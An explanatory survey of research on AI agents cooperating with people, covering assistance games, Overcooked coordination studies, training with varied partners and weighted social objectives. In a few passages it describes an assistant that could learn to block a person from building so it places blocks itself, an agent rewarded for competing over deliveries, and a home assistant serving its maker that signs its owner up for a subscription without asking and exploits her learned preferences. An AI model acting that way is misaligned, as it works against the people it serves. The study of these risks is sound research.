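AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level through self-play. A neural network estimates four things:

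- which actions look promising
- how well the rest of the task is likely to go
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next

A tree search uses the last two estimates to simulate possible futures, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual outcomes.

In simulation, the new assistant built about 27% of the house, while the best PPO version built 7%. Using a different simulated builder, Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the new assistant with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. They trained one to predict what a builder would do next and fine-tuned the other to imitate a human expert assistant.

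| Assistant | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

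The imitating assistant was a weak baseline because its examples of expert help came from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots to give answers people rate highly. They argue that assistance games would be better for chatbots because a model would have an incentive to ask questions and none to deceive its user. This is still a proposal, and it depends on a second language model correctly judging whether the user's task is done.

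### Learning together over many encounters

AssistanceZero works well in tests but comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms that have one. In the paper's version of the game, a person and an agent interact for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees her current goal and acts, the agent sees her action and responds, and both receive a payoff.

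The guarantee compares their total payoff with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. With ten goals and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs, too many to check one by one. The new algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best total (a share of $1 - 1/e$), minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than $T$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

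The total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the agent start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to agent policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

These guarantees require the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which real users won't do. The agent must also see the payoff after every round, although in many assistance problems it never finds out exactly how satisfied the person was. The person's goals can change between rounds, but the guarantees assume that these changes aren't a response to what the agent has done.

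### Testing the charge of selfishness

Azaria's criticism that agents act selfishly doesn't apply to how an assistance agent treats its principal. The kitchen robot has no separate payoff to pursue at the cook's expense, and it asks before dicing because it would share any loss to her.

The agent may still be selfish on the person's behalf. On the narrow road, a car whose passenger valued only the car's points would push ahead at other drivers' expense, since the game includes the passenger's goal but not theirs. Extending the assistance game to the other driver doesn't solve this, because the car would then have to serve two people who both want to go first.

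The model also assumes that the agent's developer wants only what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since a programmer who knew the correct payoff could build it into the agent. But a company may know what its customers want and still prefer something else.

In Azaria's example, a home assistant encourages its owner to sign up for a product. Suppose a subscription leaves her 5 worse off and earns the maker 8. An agent that shared her payoff wouldn't sign her up. An agent that maximised the sum of both payoffs would gain 3 by signing her up without asking, and nothing by asking, because she would refuse. Its incentive to let her decide disappears as soon as her payoff differs from the maker's. If she has been teaching it her preferences, believing it works only for her, it can also use them to sell to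 her.

Laidlaw and colleagues came across a similar problem when they tried to help PPO learn by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The assistant built slightly more, but they warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building so that it could place those blocks instead.

### When the human model is wrong

Bayes' rule can't recover a goal that the designer left out. If the kitchen robot considers only soup and salad, the probability of stew starts at zero and stays there, whatever the cook does. Fern and colleagues likewise assume that the designer can list the possible goals. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that receives orders from a person but may depart from them when it estimates that another action would suit her better. If its model of her preferences omits something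 she cares about, it can keep making mistakes indefinitely, however many orders it receives.

The robot can also misjudge how reliable the cook is. If she actually errs half the time, letting her decide is worth −1, which is worse than doing nothing, but a robot that assumed a 20% error rate would still ask her. The designer can detect this mistake from how often people intervene. With a 60% chance of soup and a 20% error rate, the cook should stop the robot 44% of the time. If she stops it much more or less often, either the robot's beliefs about her goal or its model of her errors is wrong.

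People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs she doesn't yet know. A robot that correctly modelled how she learns improved her results. A robot that assumed she already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped could leave her worse off than having no robot, because it mistook her early experiments for settled preferences.

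Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models by training an assistant with each one and testing it with all the others. Models that simply maximised the payoff finished almost the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. These models also predicted people's moves poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst. Models that imitated recorded players predicted moves well but finished no more than 41% of the house in that time. Models that combined imitation with planning built at about the same speed as people and produced the best assistants.

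Another response is to avoid inferring the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, so that she can reach many different outcomes. This avoids acting on a wrong guess, but she doesn't always want to keep many options open. For example, a cook who has decided on soup wants the vegetables diced, even if that means she can no longer make a salad.

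### More than one principal

A standard assistance game has one person and one $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing goals only as a subject for future research.

Suppose two housemates share a heating system that models them as one person. One wants 18 °C and the other wants 23 °C, and the system initially assigns the two temperatures equal probability. In its model, someone who wants 18 °C is nine times as likely to turn the heating down as someone who wants 23 °C, and the reverse holds for turning it up. If the first housemate turns it down five times and the second turns it up three times, the odds in favour of 18 °C become $9^{5-3} = 81$ to 1. The system now assigns a probability of almost 99% to "the person" wanting 18 °C, and treats the second housemate's adjustments as noise.

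Asking doesn't help, because the answer depends on who is at home. It also gives each housemate a reason to press the button more often than she otherwise would. A designer can spot the mistake by checking whether the system's predictions improve when it knows which housemate is acting. If they do, the system needs a separate $\theta$ for each housemate and a rule for weighing one person's comfort against the other's. It can infer each housemate's preferred temperature from her behaviour, but the designer or the housemates have to choose the rule.

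## Making a shared-goal agent work with new people

The heating system failed because its two users wanted different temperatures. Agents can also fail when everyone has the same goal, because they still have to predict how other people will pursue it.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with two small decision trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does. The payoffs in this table fit both trees.

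| | Person then goes left | Person then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the game is zero-sum and the table gives the agent's payoff. The agent expects the person to go left whatever it does, because that gives the agent its lowest payoff. It therefore goes right and expects 3. If the person then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

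Now suppose both parties receive the payoff in the table. The agent expects the person to help it reach the best outcome, 8, so it goes left. If the person goes left by mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff.

The minimax guarantee makes the agent's predicted payoff a floor. In a common-payoff game, the prediction is a ceiling. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_H^*$ are the best pair of policies, then for every policy $\pi_H$ that a person might follow,

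$$U(\pi_A^*, \pi_H) \;\le\; U(\pi_A^*, \pi_H^*).$$

A cooperative agent therefore needs to know how often people depart from the plan. If a person departs from it with probability $e$, going left is worth $8 - 7e$ and going right is worth $7 - 4e$, so going left is better only if she departs from the plan less than a third of the time.

### Conventions that people don't share

An agent and a person can also coordinate badly when neither makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This worked well between them, but no human partner would understand it at once.

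Agents trained through self-play settle on such conventions by chance. One copy of the agent happens to do something slightly more often, the other copy learns to rely on it, and both keep doing it because it works. The payoff is no higher for conventions that people would recognise.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how well agents work with partners from other training runs. In their task, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which they can share out in 24 ways. Agents from the same self-play run scored 990 together, but agents from different runs scored 77 on average. All the agents were competent and had the same payoff, so the drop came from their incompatible habits.

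### The first Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 points, which both players receive as their payoff. The five kitchens, which later studies also use, pose different problems:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
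|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a loop and block each other if they go opposite ways |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and deliver soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them round, but this isn't obvious |

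To build a human model, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 two-person games in each kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a neural network on each to predict a player's next move, a method called behaviour cloning. They used one network as the human model for training agents and the other as a simulated person for testing them. Both networks sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same position.

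They then compared four kinds of learning agent:

- a self-play agent
- an agent from a population that trained together, in which altered copies of the best members replaced the worst
- an agent that learned by playing with the human model
- the human model itself, which imitated people

The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled even to match the imitator. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the simulated person was less skilled than their usual partner. To measure that part, the researchers trained a benchmark agent with the simulated person used in the test. The benchmark scored less than a pair of self-play agents, but far more than a self-play agent did with the simulated person. The rest of the drop therefore came from the agents being adapted to a different partner. The agent trained with the human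 model came closer to the benchmark.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners in two of the kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well. A planner that used the human model from the other set of recordings got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse, even though both models came from the same kind of data. An approximate human model that is useful for training can therefore still make a planner fail.

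In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play and population agents. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with this agent also did significantly better than two people playing together.

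The agent's advantage over self-play agents was smaller with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the simulated person couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the delivery counter even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much of the difference came from adaptation.

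The self-play agents' habits also caused trouble in other layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there while their human partners filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they expected everyone to go round in a particular direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible and led or followed depending on the task.

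The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may instead have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without a human model. Later researchers tested that possibility.

### Training with varied partners

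Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play, each from a different random start.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

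If $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool, the new agent's task is

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}}\,\big[\,U(\pi_A, \pi_P)\,\big].$$

Agents from separate training runs have different conventions, and earlier versions of those agents stand in for less skilled people. Since these partners can't change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The less skilled partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game when the final agent trained with all the versions and when it trained with only the fully trained ones.

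| Test partner | All versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with self-play, population or human-model agents, and people preferred it as a partner. Like people, it used both pots almost equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

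This result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without recordings of them. It is weaker evidence that recordings are unnecessary, because the human model in this comparison learned from only five games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as in the original study. Strouse and colleagues also warn that training for more complex games might require an unrealistically large pool of partners.

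### Training with partners who want something else

The partners in fictitious co-play differ in habits and skill, but they all pursue the game's score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues designed a kitchen that shows why this is a problem. Customers order soup made from either three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent did too. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

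Yu and colleagues instead gave some training partners payoffs of their own:

$$u_P(s, a_A, a_P) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s, a_A, a_P)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch them even if this lowers the score. Each such partner learns alongside another agent that pursues the ordinary score, so the two play a general-sum game. The researchers then remove near-duplicates, fill half the pool with ordinary partners, and train the final agent to maximise the game's score with the whole pool.

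The new agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents trained with earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. But in the onion-only kitchens, its scores with learned human models were often no better than those of the earlier methods. In Coordination Ring, for instance, it scored about 160 and fictitious co-play scored about 161. Yu and colleagues found that the human models reproduced only a small part of the range of real people's play, so a developer who relied on them would have missed most of the benefit.

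In the human study, 60 volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. They clearly preferred the new agent during free play. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained some. It also scored about as well as the others with people who preferred onions. In two of the simpler kitchens, all the agents scored similarly.

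Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some payoff would lead a partner to play that way. But a random search tries only a few payoffs, the designer has to choose the list of events, and the proof doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

The final agent helps with tomato soup because customers pay for it, whereas an assistance agent would adopt its partner's goal. If its partner wanted to make a soup that nobody had ordered, the final agent would have no reason to help.

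### Training in many kitchens

A habit such as always using the top pot stops working if the pots move. Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, closer to those that people use. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training an agent only with copies of itself and moving the onions, pots and delivery counters between games. The agent worked well with people it had never played with.

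Varying the kitchen during training doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and compared their choices in the same situation in Counter Circuit. Some preferred to walk left with an onion, while others turned to the pot above them.

Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, varies both kitchens and partners. They first train several agents separately, each through self-play in many kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions. A new agent then plays with random members of this pool in random kitchens. If $m$ is the kitchen, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of possible kitchens and $L$ the agent's error in predicting what the kitchen will look like after the next step, training solves

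$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\,\pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}}\,\big[\,U(\pi_A, \pi_P; m)\,\big] - \lambda L.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much accurate prediction matters. The agent has to learn about its partner to predict well, because what happens next depends on both their moves. Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners and kitchens, without much success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with separately trained partners.

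A simpler task, in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals, tested which changes each method could handle. All the methods worked with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. The table shows what happened when the locations changed.

| Training | New locations, familiar partner | New locations, new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, fixed locations | Failed | Failed |
| Fictitious co-play, fixed locations | Failed | Failed |
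| Self-play, varied locations | Worked well | About half the score of Cross-Environment Co-Play |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Worked well | Best score |

Self-play with varied locations also did worse when only the partner was new, so experience of many places didn't fully prepare an agent for new partners. Agents with experience of many partners weren't prepared for new places.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one game with each of six agents, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than every other agent in both kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable, less frustrating, and less likely to get in their way. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

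The agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the right-hand pot, which is closer, and relies on the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Its internal estimate of a human partner's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the person reported.

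People tried the agent in only two kitchens, with the same kinds of equipment and the same task as in training. A household robot would also face new tasks and goals. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the prediction task helps, since the agent seems to learn a partner's general skill level but not their specific intentions.

### Other recent human studies

Kang and colleagues' method produces varied partners by blocking parts of the task. A partner loses points for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing on a particular square, so it has to find another way to do the job. As training goes on, the method becomes less likely to block essential steps, such as picking up a plate. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself to maximize the ordinary score. In a study with 40 people, it scored highest in all five kitchens and had the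 fewest collisions per delivery.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training with varied partners isn't enough when a task requires a long chain of steps before anyone earns points. They reward agents for actions that make a teammate more likely to take an important next step. They then train a new agent to steer its team towards the patterns of the highest-scoring teams. Ten of the 30 participants each played with one agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as a third team member. For each team size, the method significantly outperformed both rival methods in one of three game kitchens.

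In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train an agent to switch between a few routines that should each stay recognisable with different partners. In tests with 19 people, it scored 30% to 75% more than one earlier method, depending on the kitchen. But in four of the five kitchens, the agent lost 20 points during training whenever its partner delivered a soup, which cancelled the shared reward. This penalty encourages the agent to do its share, but could also lead it to compete with the person over deliveries. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly feared that a building assistant might stop people from placing blocks.

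| Study | People | Rival methods | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 5 | Best in both kitchens |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 6 | Best in all five kitchens |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 2 | Clearly better in one of three kitchens for each team size |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 19 | 1 | Better in all five kitchens |

None of these studies compared its method with any of the other three, so they don't establish which is best.

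Another approach is to work out the partner's style during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that groups recorded play into $K$ styles and gives each a weight $w_c$. After every move $a$ by the partner, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\,P_c(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

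Here $P_c(a)$ is the probability of that move under style $c$, and $\eta$ sets the learning speed. With $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step keeps every style's weight above a small minimum, in case the partner changes style.

Suppose there are three styles and the partner switches to one whose weight has fallen to one in a million. If each new move fits that style nine times better than the others, Bayes' rule alone takes seven moves to give it the largest weight. Adding the second step with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces this to two moves. In simulation, when the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, an agent without the second step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

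The full agent had the highest team score in a study with 119 people. But with simulated partners in a version of Forced Coordination, an agent without the adaptive machinery did better, scoring 79 against the full agent's 57 in one comparison. The researchers suspect that training with many ineffective partners left the adaptive agent with too little practice at completing the task. Adding more varied partners can therefore do harm if too few of them are effective.

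### Testing with unfamiliar partners

A developer can start by pairing agents from separate training runs, which takes few resources and reveals conventions that testing an agent with copies of itself would miss. The table shows Kang and colleagues' results for four methods. Each cell gives the agent's score with a copy of itself, followed by its score with separately trained partners.

| Training | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
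|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 → 32 | 287 → 41 | 253 → 187 | 200 → 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 → 107 | 159 → 166 | 224 → 227 | 128 → 140 |
| Self-play in many kitchens | 82 → 52 | 203 → 175 | 221 → 219 | 112 → 81 |
| State blocking | 246 → 168 | 333 → 316 | 257 → 256 | 193 → 160 |

The score with new partners matters more than the size of the drop. In Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play's score doesn't drop with new partners, but state blocking still scores higher with them. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method's settings for each environment, which may have given it an advantage.

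In three of these four kitchens, agents trained by self-play in many kitchens do worse with new partners than agents trained by fictitious co-play. But the table covers only standard kitchens, where agents trained by the other three methods could practise directly. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents in 100 newly generated kitchens, those that had trained in a single kitchen failed.

Separately trained agents may still share habits from their training method, so the test should include partners trained in other ways. The developer should also keep some partners and some kitchens out of training, then compare the agent's scores across all four combinations of familiar and new. If both change at once, the developer can't tell which change caused a low score.

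Simulated people are useful for rejecting weak agents early, but they can mislead. In the original Overcooked study, the simulated person couldn't adapt, which exaggerated the benefit of a human model. Sheng and Paleja's method outscored a rival by 107% in one two-player kitchen when the partners were language models with different personalities, but by 16% when they were real people. Ahmad and colleagues' tests with a simulated person correctly predicted which of two agents people would do better with, but not the kitchen where that agent would score highest. It scored highest in Cramped Room with the simulated person and in Asymmetric Advantages with real people.

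The instructions and timing in a human study also affect the results. People who only have to maximise the score may adapt to a stubborn agent, so Yu and colleagues were right to let them play freely first. Sheng and Paleja's game waited for every player before each step, which removed time pressure. In the study of agents that track a partner's style, people typically made only three or four moves in the time the game allowed for ten, so the researchers slowed the agents down.

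After deployment, designers can look for collisions, long waits and people undoing the agent's work. They can also compare the agent's score when working with people to the score it would get with a copy of itself. If the score with people is much lower, the agent may be acting as if its partner behaves the way it does.

### Wrong goals or narrow training?

Designers who assume that a person has the same payoff as the agent often also assume that she will pursue it in the way the agent expects. Most of the losses in these experiments come from the second assumption.

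Agents that share a payoff can still fail with new partners if their training was too narrow. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, self-play agents lost 246 of their 287 points when paired with separately trained partners that had exactly the same goal. Training with varied partners recovered much of this loss without changing the payoff. Narrow training also caused the failures in new kitchens.

Teamwork makes these failures more harmful. When two parties depend on each other, both do worse if one does something the other didn't expect, and when several plans are equally good, the parties have more ways to choose different ones. This would be true even if the designer had understood everyone's goals perfectly.

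In the tomato kitchen, the assumption about payoffs was wrong as well. Partners with varied habits and skills didn't help, because none of them wanted to make tomato soup. Varying the payoffs solved the problem, which supports Azaria's claim that agents generalise badly when their designers leave out people's goals. The other experiments show that agents can generalise badly even when their designers model those goals correctly.

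Differences in people's goals probably matter more in real cooperation than in Overcooked, where both players get the same score and researchers usually ask them to maximise it. A real kitchen has no score, and one cook may care about speed while another cares about keeping the counter clean.

Designers can tell the two causes of failure apart by changing one thing at a time. If an agent fails with separately trained partners that pursue the same payoff, it needs more varied training. If it succeeds with them but fails with equally skilled partners that pursue other payoffs, the designer needs to represent those payoffs too.

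## Building for goals that partly agree

A designer can represent another person's payoffs by adding them to the agent's own objective. Azaria calls this social optimisation. Instead of maximising its own payoff $u_A$, the agent maximises

$$\beta\,u_A + (1-\beta)\,u_H,$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the agent is selfish. At $\beta = 0.5$ both payoffs count equally, which amounts to maximising their sum. At $\beta = 0$ only the person's payoff counts, as it does for an assistance agent that already knows its principal's goal.

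### Why a selfish agent might use it

Shapira and Azaria (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, recommend the weighted objective even when the designer cares only about the agent's payoff. They argue that models of people built from limited data are often wrong, and that people tend to depart from the models' predictions in ways that benefit themselves. An agent already aiming for an outcome the person likes loses less from such departures. People may also return a favour, or punish a selfish agent even when doing so lowers their own payoff.

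On the narrow road, if 56% of people yield, pushing gains the agent 8 points more on average than yielding but leaves the person 72 points worse off. An agent that gives weight $\beta$ to its own points and $1-\beta$ to the person's pushes only if $8\beta > 72(1-\beta)$, or $\beta > 0.9$. With any smaller $\beta$ it yields, and gives up 8 points per meeting if the human model is right.

If people get tired of pushy cars and yield only 30% of the time, pushing earns 30 and yielding earns 35. The weighted agent then does better than the selfish agent, although their human models are equally wrong. The weight protects against errors in the model, but here it helps only if the yielding rate drops below 40%.

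### Deriving the weight

Shapira and Azaria's rule for choosing $\beta$ uses $\rho$, the correlation between the two players' total payoffs in recorded games, and $\mu$, how often the human model correctly predicts the person's next action.

Let $H$ be the highest payoff the agent could expect, $L$ a low payoff, and $w$ the share of the distance from $L$ to $H$ that the agent covers.

1. Suppose an agent that pursues its own payoff covers a share $\mu$, because its plans work as well as its predictions. An agent that pursues the person's payoff covers a share $\rho$, because she helps it and her success carries over to the agent. Mixing the two gives $w = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\rho$. This is a straight line in $\beta$, so the best choice would always be 0 or 1.
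2. But the model becomes less accurate when a planner exploits it. Shapira and Azaria assume that accuracy falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, and that a fully selfish agent is left with half of it:

$$w(\beta) = \beta\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right)\mu + (1-\beta)\,\rho$$

3. The slope of this curve is $\mu(1-\beta) - \rho$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\rho}{\mu}.$$

For example, if the correlation is 0.4 and the model is 80% accurate, the agent gives equal weight to its own payoff and the human's. A more accurate model lets the agent give more weight to its own payoff, and a higher correlation leads it to give more weight to the human's.

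The result depends heavily on the assumption that accuracy halves. Shapira and Azaria first considered letting it fall to zero, which would give a $\beta$ half as large. The derivation also assumes that:

- the designer knows both parties' payoffs
- the person adapts perfectly in pursuit of her own payoff
- her success benefits the agent in proportion to the correlation
- accuracy on single moves translates directly into payoff over a whole game

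The last assumption is doubtful in long encounters. A model that predicts each move with 85% accuracy gets ten in a row right only about 20% of the time, if its errors are independent.

The payoffs also need a common unit. If a designer recorded the person's payoff in cents instead of dollars, the rule would give the same $\beta$, because correlation doesn't depend on units, but the person's payoff would count a hundred times as much in the objective.

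The formula can give values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the payoffs are negatively correlated, $\beta$ exceeds 1. A value of 1.4, taken literally, would make the agent sacrifice its own points to reduce the person's. The curve has a single peak, so the best permitted value is the end of the range nearest that peak, which here is 1. If $\rho$ is greater than $\mu$, $\beta$ is negative and the best permitted value is 0. In that case the designer should still keep a small positive weight on the agent's payoff, because an agent with $\beta = 0$ may have no reason to finish its own task.

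### The single-track road

Shapira and Azaria recruited 470 people online to play their grid version of the narrow road once each. The grid has two rows of six squares. Players can move forward only in the upper row and use the lower row to let the other player pass. Four simple programs played first to collect data. The researchers then counted how often people chose each action in each situation, and a planner computed the best policy against those frequencies.

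| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always advances | −16.27 | −18.40 |
| Gives way when a collision is possible | −2.29 | −0.86 |
| Selfish planner ($\beta = 1$) | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Planner with equal weights ($\beta = 0.5$) | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| Planner with $\beta = 0.13$ | 15.87 | 17.12 |

The rule gave a $\beta$ of 0.13, and the agent using that value was the only one with a positive average score. It averaged 21 points more than the selfish planner. A player who collides scores roughly 125 points less than one who crosses smoothly, so this gap is equivalent to about 17 fewer collisions per 100 games. People rated the agent as the least aggressive and the most generous, but they found it less predictable than any other agent except one that moved at random.

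The planners' own forecasts support Azaria's warning about overestimation. Shapira and Azaria report that the human model predicted a score of 14.47 for the selfish planner, which got −5.33. With equal weights, the model predicted 12.34 and the planner got −2.35. The model underestimated the agent with $\beta = 0.13$, which scored more than twice the predicted 7.55.

In another test, with $\beta = 0$, the agent moved down to the lower row and stayed there forever to keep out of the person's way. Once she had reached her destination, nothing the agent did could affect her payoff, so it had no reason to move, even though it lost a point at every step and never reached its own destination.

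This failure also counts against the derivation. With $\rho/\mu = 0.87$, the formula predicts that an agent with $\beta = 0$ will cover 99% as much of the distance from $L$ to $H$ as one with $\beta = 0.13$, and that an agent with equal weights will cover 92% as much. In the experiment, the agent with $\beta = 0$ never finished, and the one with equal weights did only slightly better than the selfish planner. The results are good evidence for giving the person's payoff a large weight on this road, but not that the formula explains why this helps.

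The experiment also did not test the formula independently. In their 2021 paper, Shapira and Azaria reported the same scores and the same $\beta$ of 0.13, but calculated $\beta$ as $(1-\rho)/2$. The two rules give the same value here but can differ widely elsewhere. If the payoffs are uncorrelated, for example, the older rule gives equal weights, while the newer one gives a completely selfish agent.

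The high correlation probably comes largely from collisions, in which both players lose 100 points. As at the pedestrian crossing, a large shared loss can hide a conflict over who goes first.

### The cleaning game

In the second experiment, 412 people played one of three versions of a game in which two players clean up five pieces of dirt on a grid. Each player starts with 50 points and loses 5 for every move but 1 for staying put. Once the grid is clean, both receive 100 points, however much each has cleaned. Both players therefore want the grid cleaned, but each would prefer the other to do it.

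Here the agents learned by trial and error against a neural network that predicted people's moves with 81% to 87% accuracy. The rule gave $\beta$ values of 0.42, 0.74 and 0.62 for the three grids. Scores in the table appear to be in hundreds of points.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Times the person stayed put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Selfish learner | 1.10 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
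| Weighted learner | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Follows an efficient cleaning route | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2.6 |

The weighted agent scored about 8 points more than an agent that did nothing, a small but statistically significant gain. The person gained 53 points. A company that counted only the agent's score might not think the extra design work was worthwhile.

People often refused to work for the selfish agents, staying put about nine times per game, compared with once for the weighted agent. Shapira and Azaria suggest that this was either revenge or an attempt to make the agent do its share, but there is no way to tell which from the game. Each refusal lost the agent a point by prolonging the game, so eight fewer refusals would save about as many points as the weighted agent gained, though its own moves also affected its score.

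People refused more often with the agent that followed an efficient route than with the weighted agent, perhaps because they saw that the first agent would finish the job without them. They rated the weighted agent as most cooperative on the grid where $\beta$ was lowest and were least satisfied where $\beta$ was highest.

### Choosing and checking a weight

In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the person, but a designer wouldn't know this on a real road. Each participant also met the agent only once, and people who met it every day might learn to exploit its generosity. Both grids are tiny compared with traffic or a home.

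The researchers also compared very few weights. In the road experiment, they tried 0, 0.13, 0.5 and 1, so the best value could be one they didn't test, such as 0.05 or 0.3. In the cleaning game, they compared the rule's weights only with complete selfishness.

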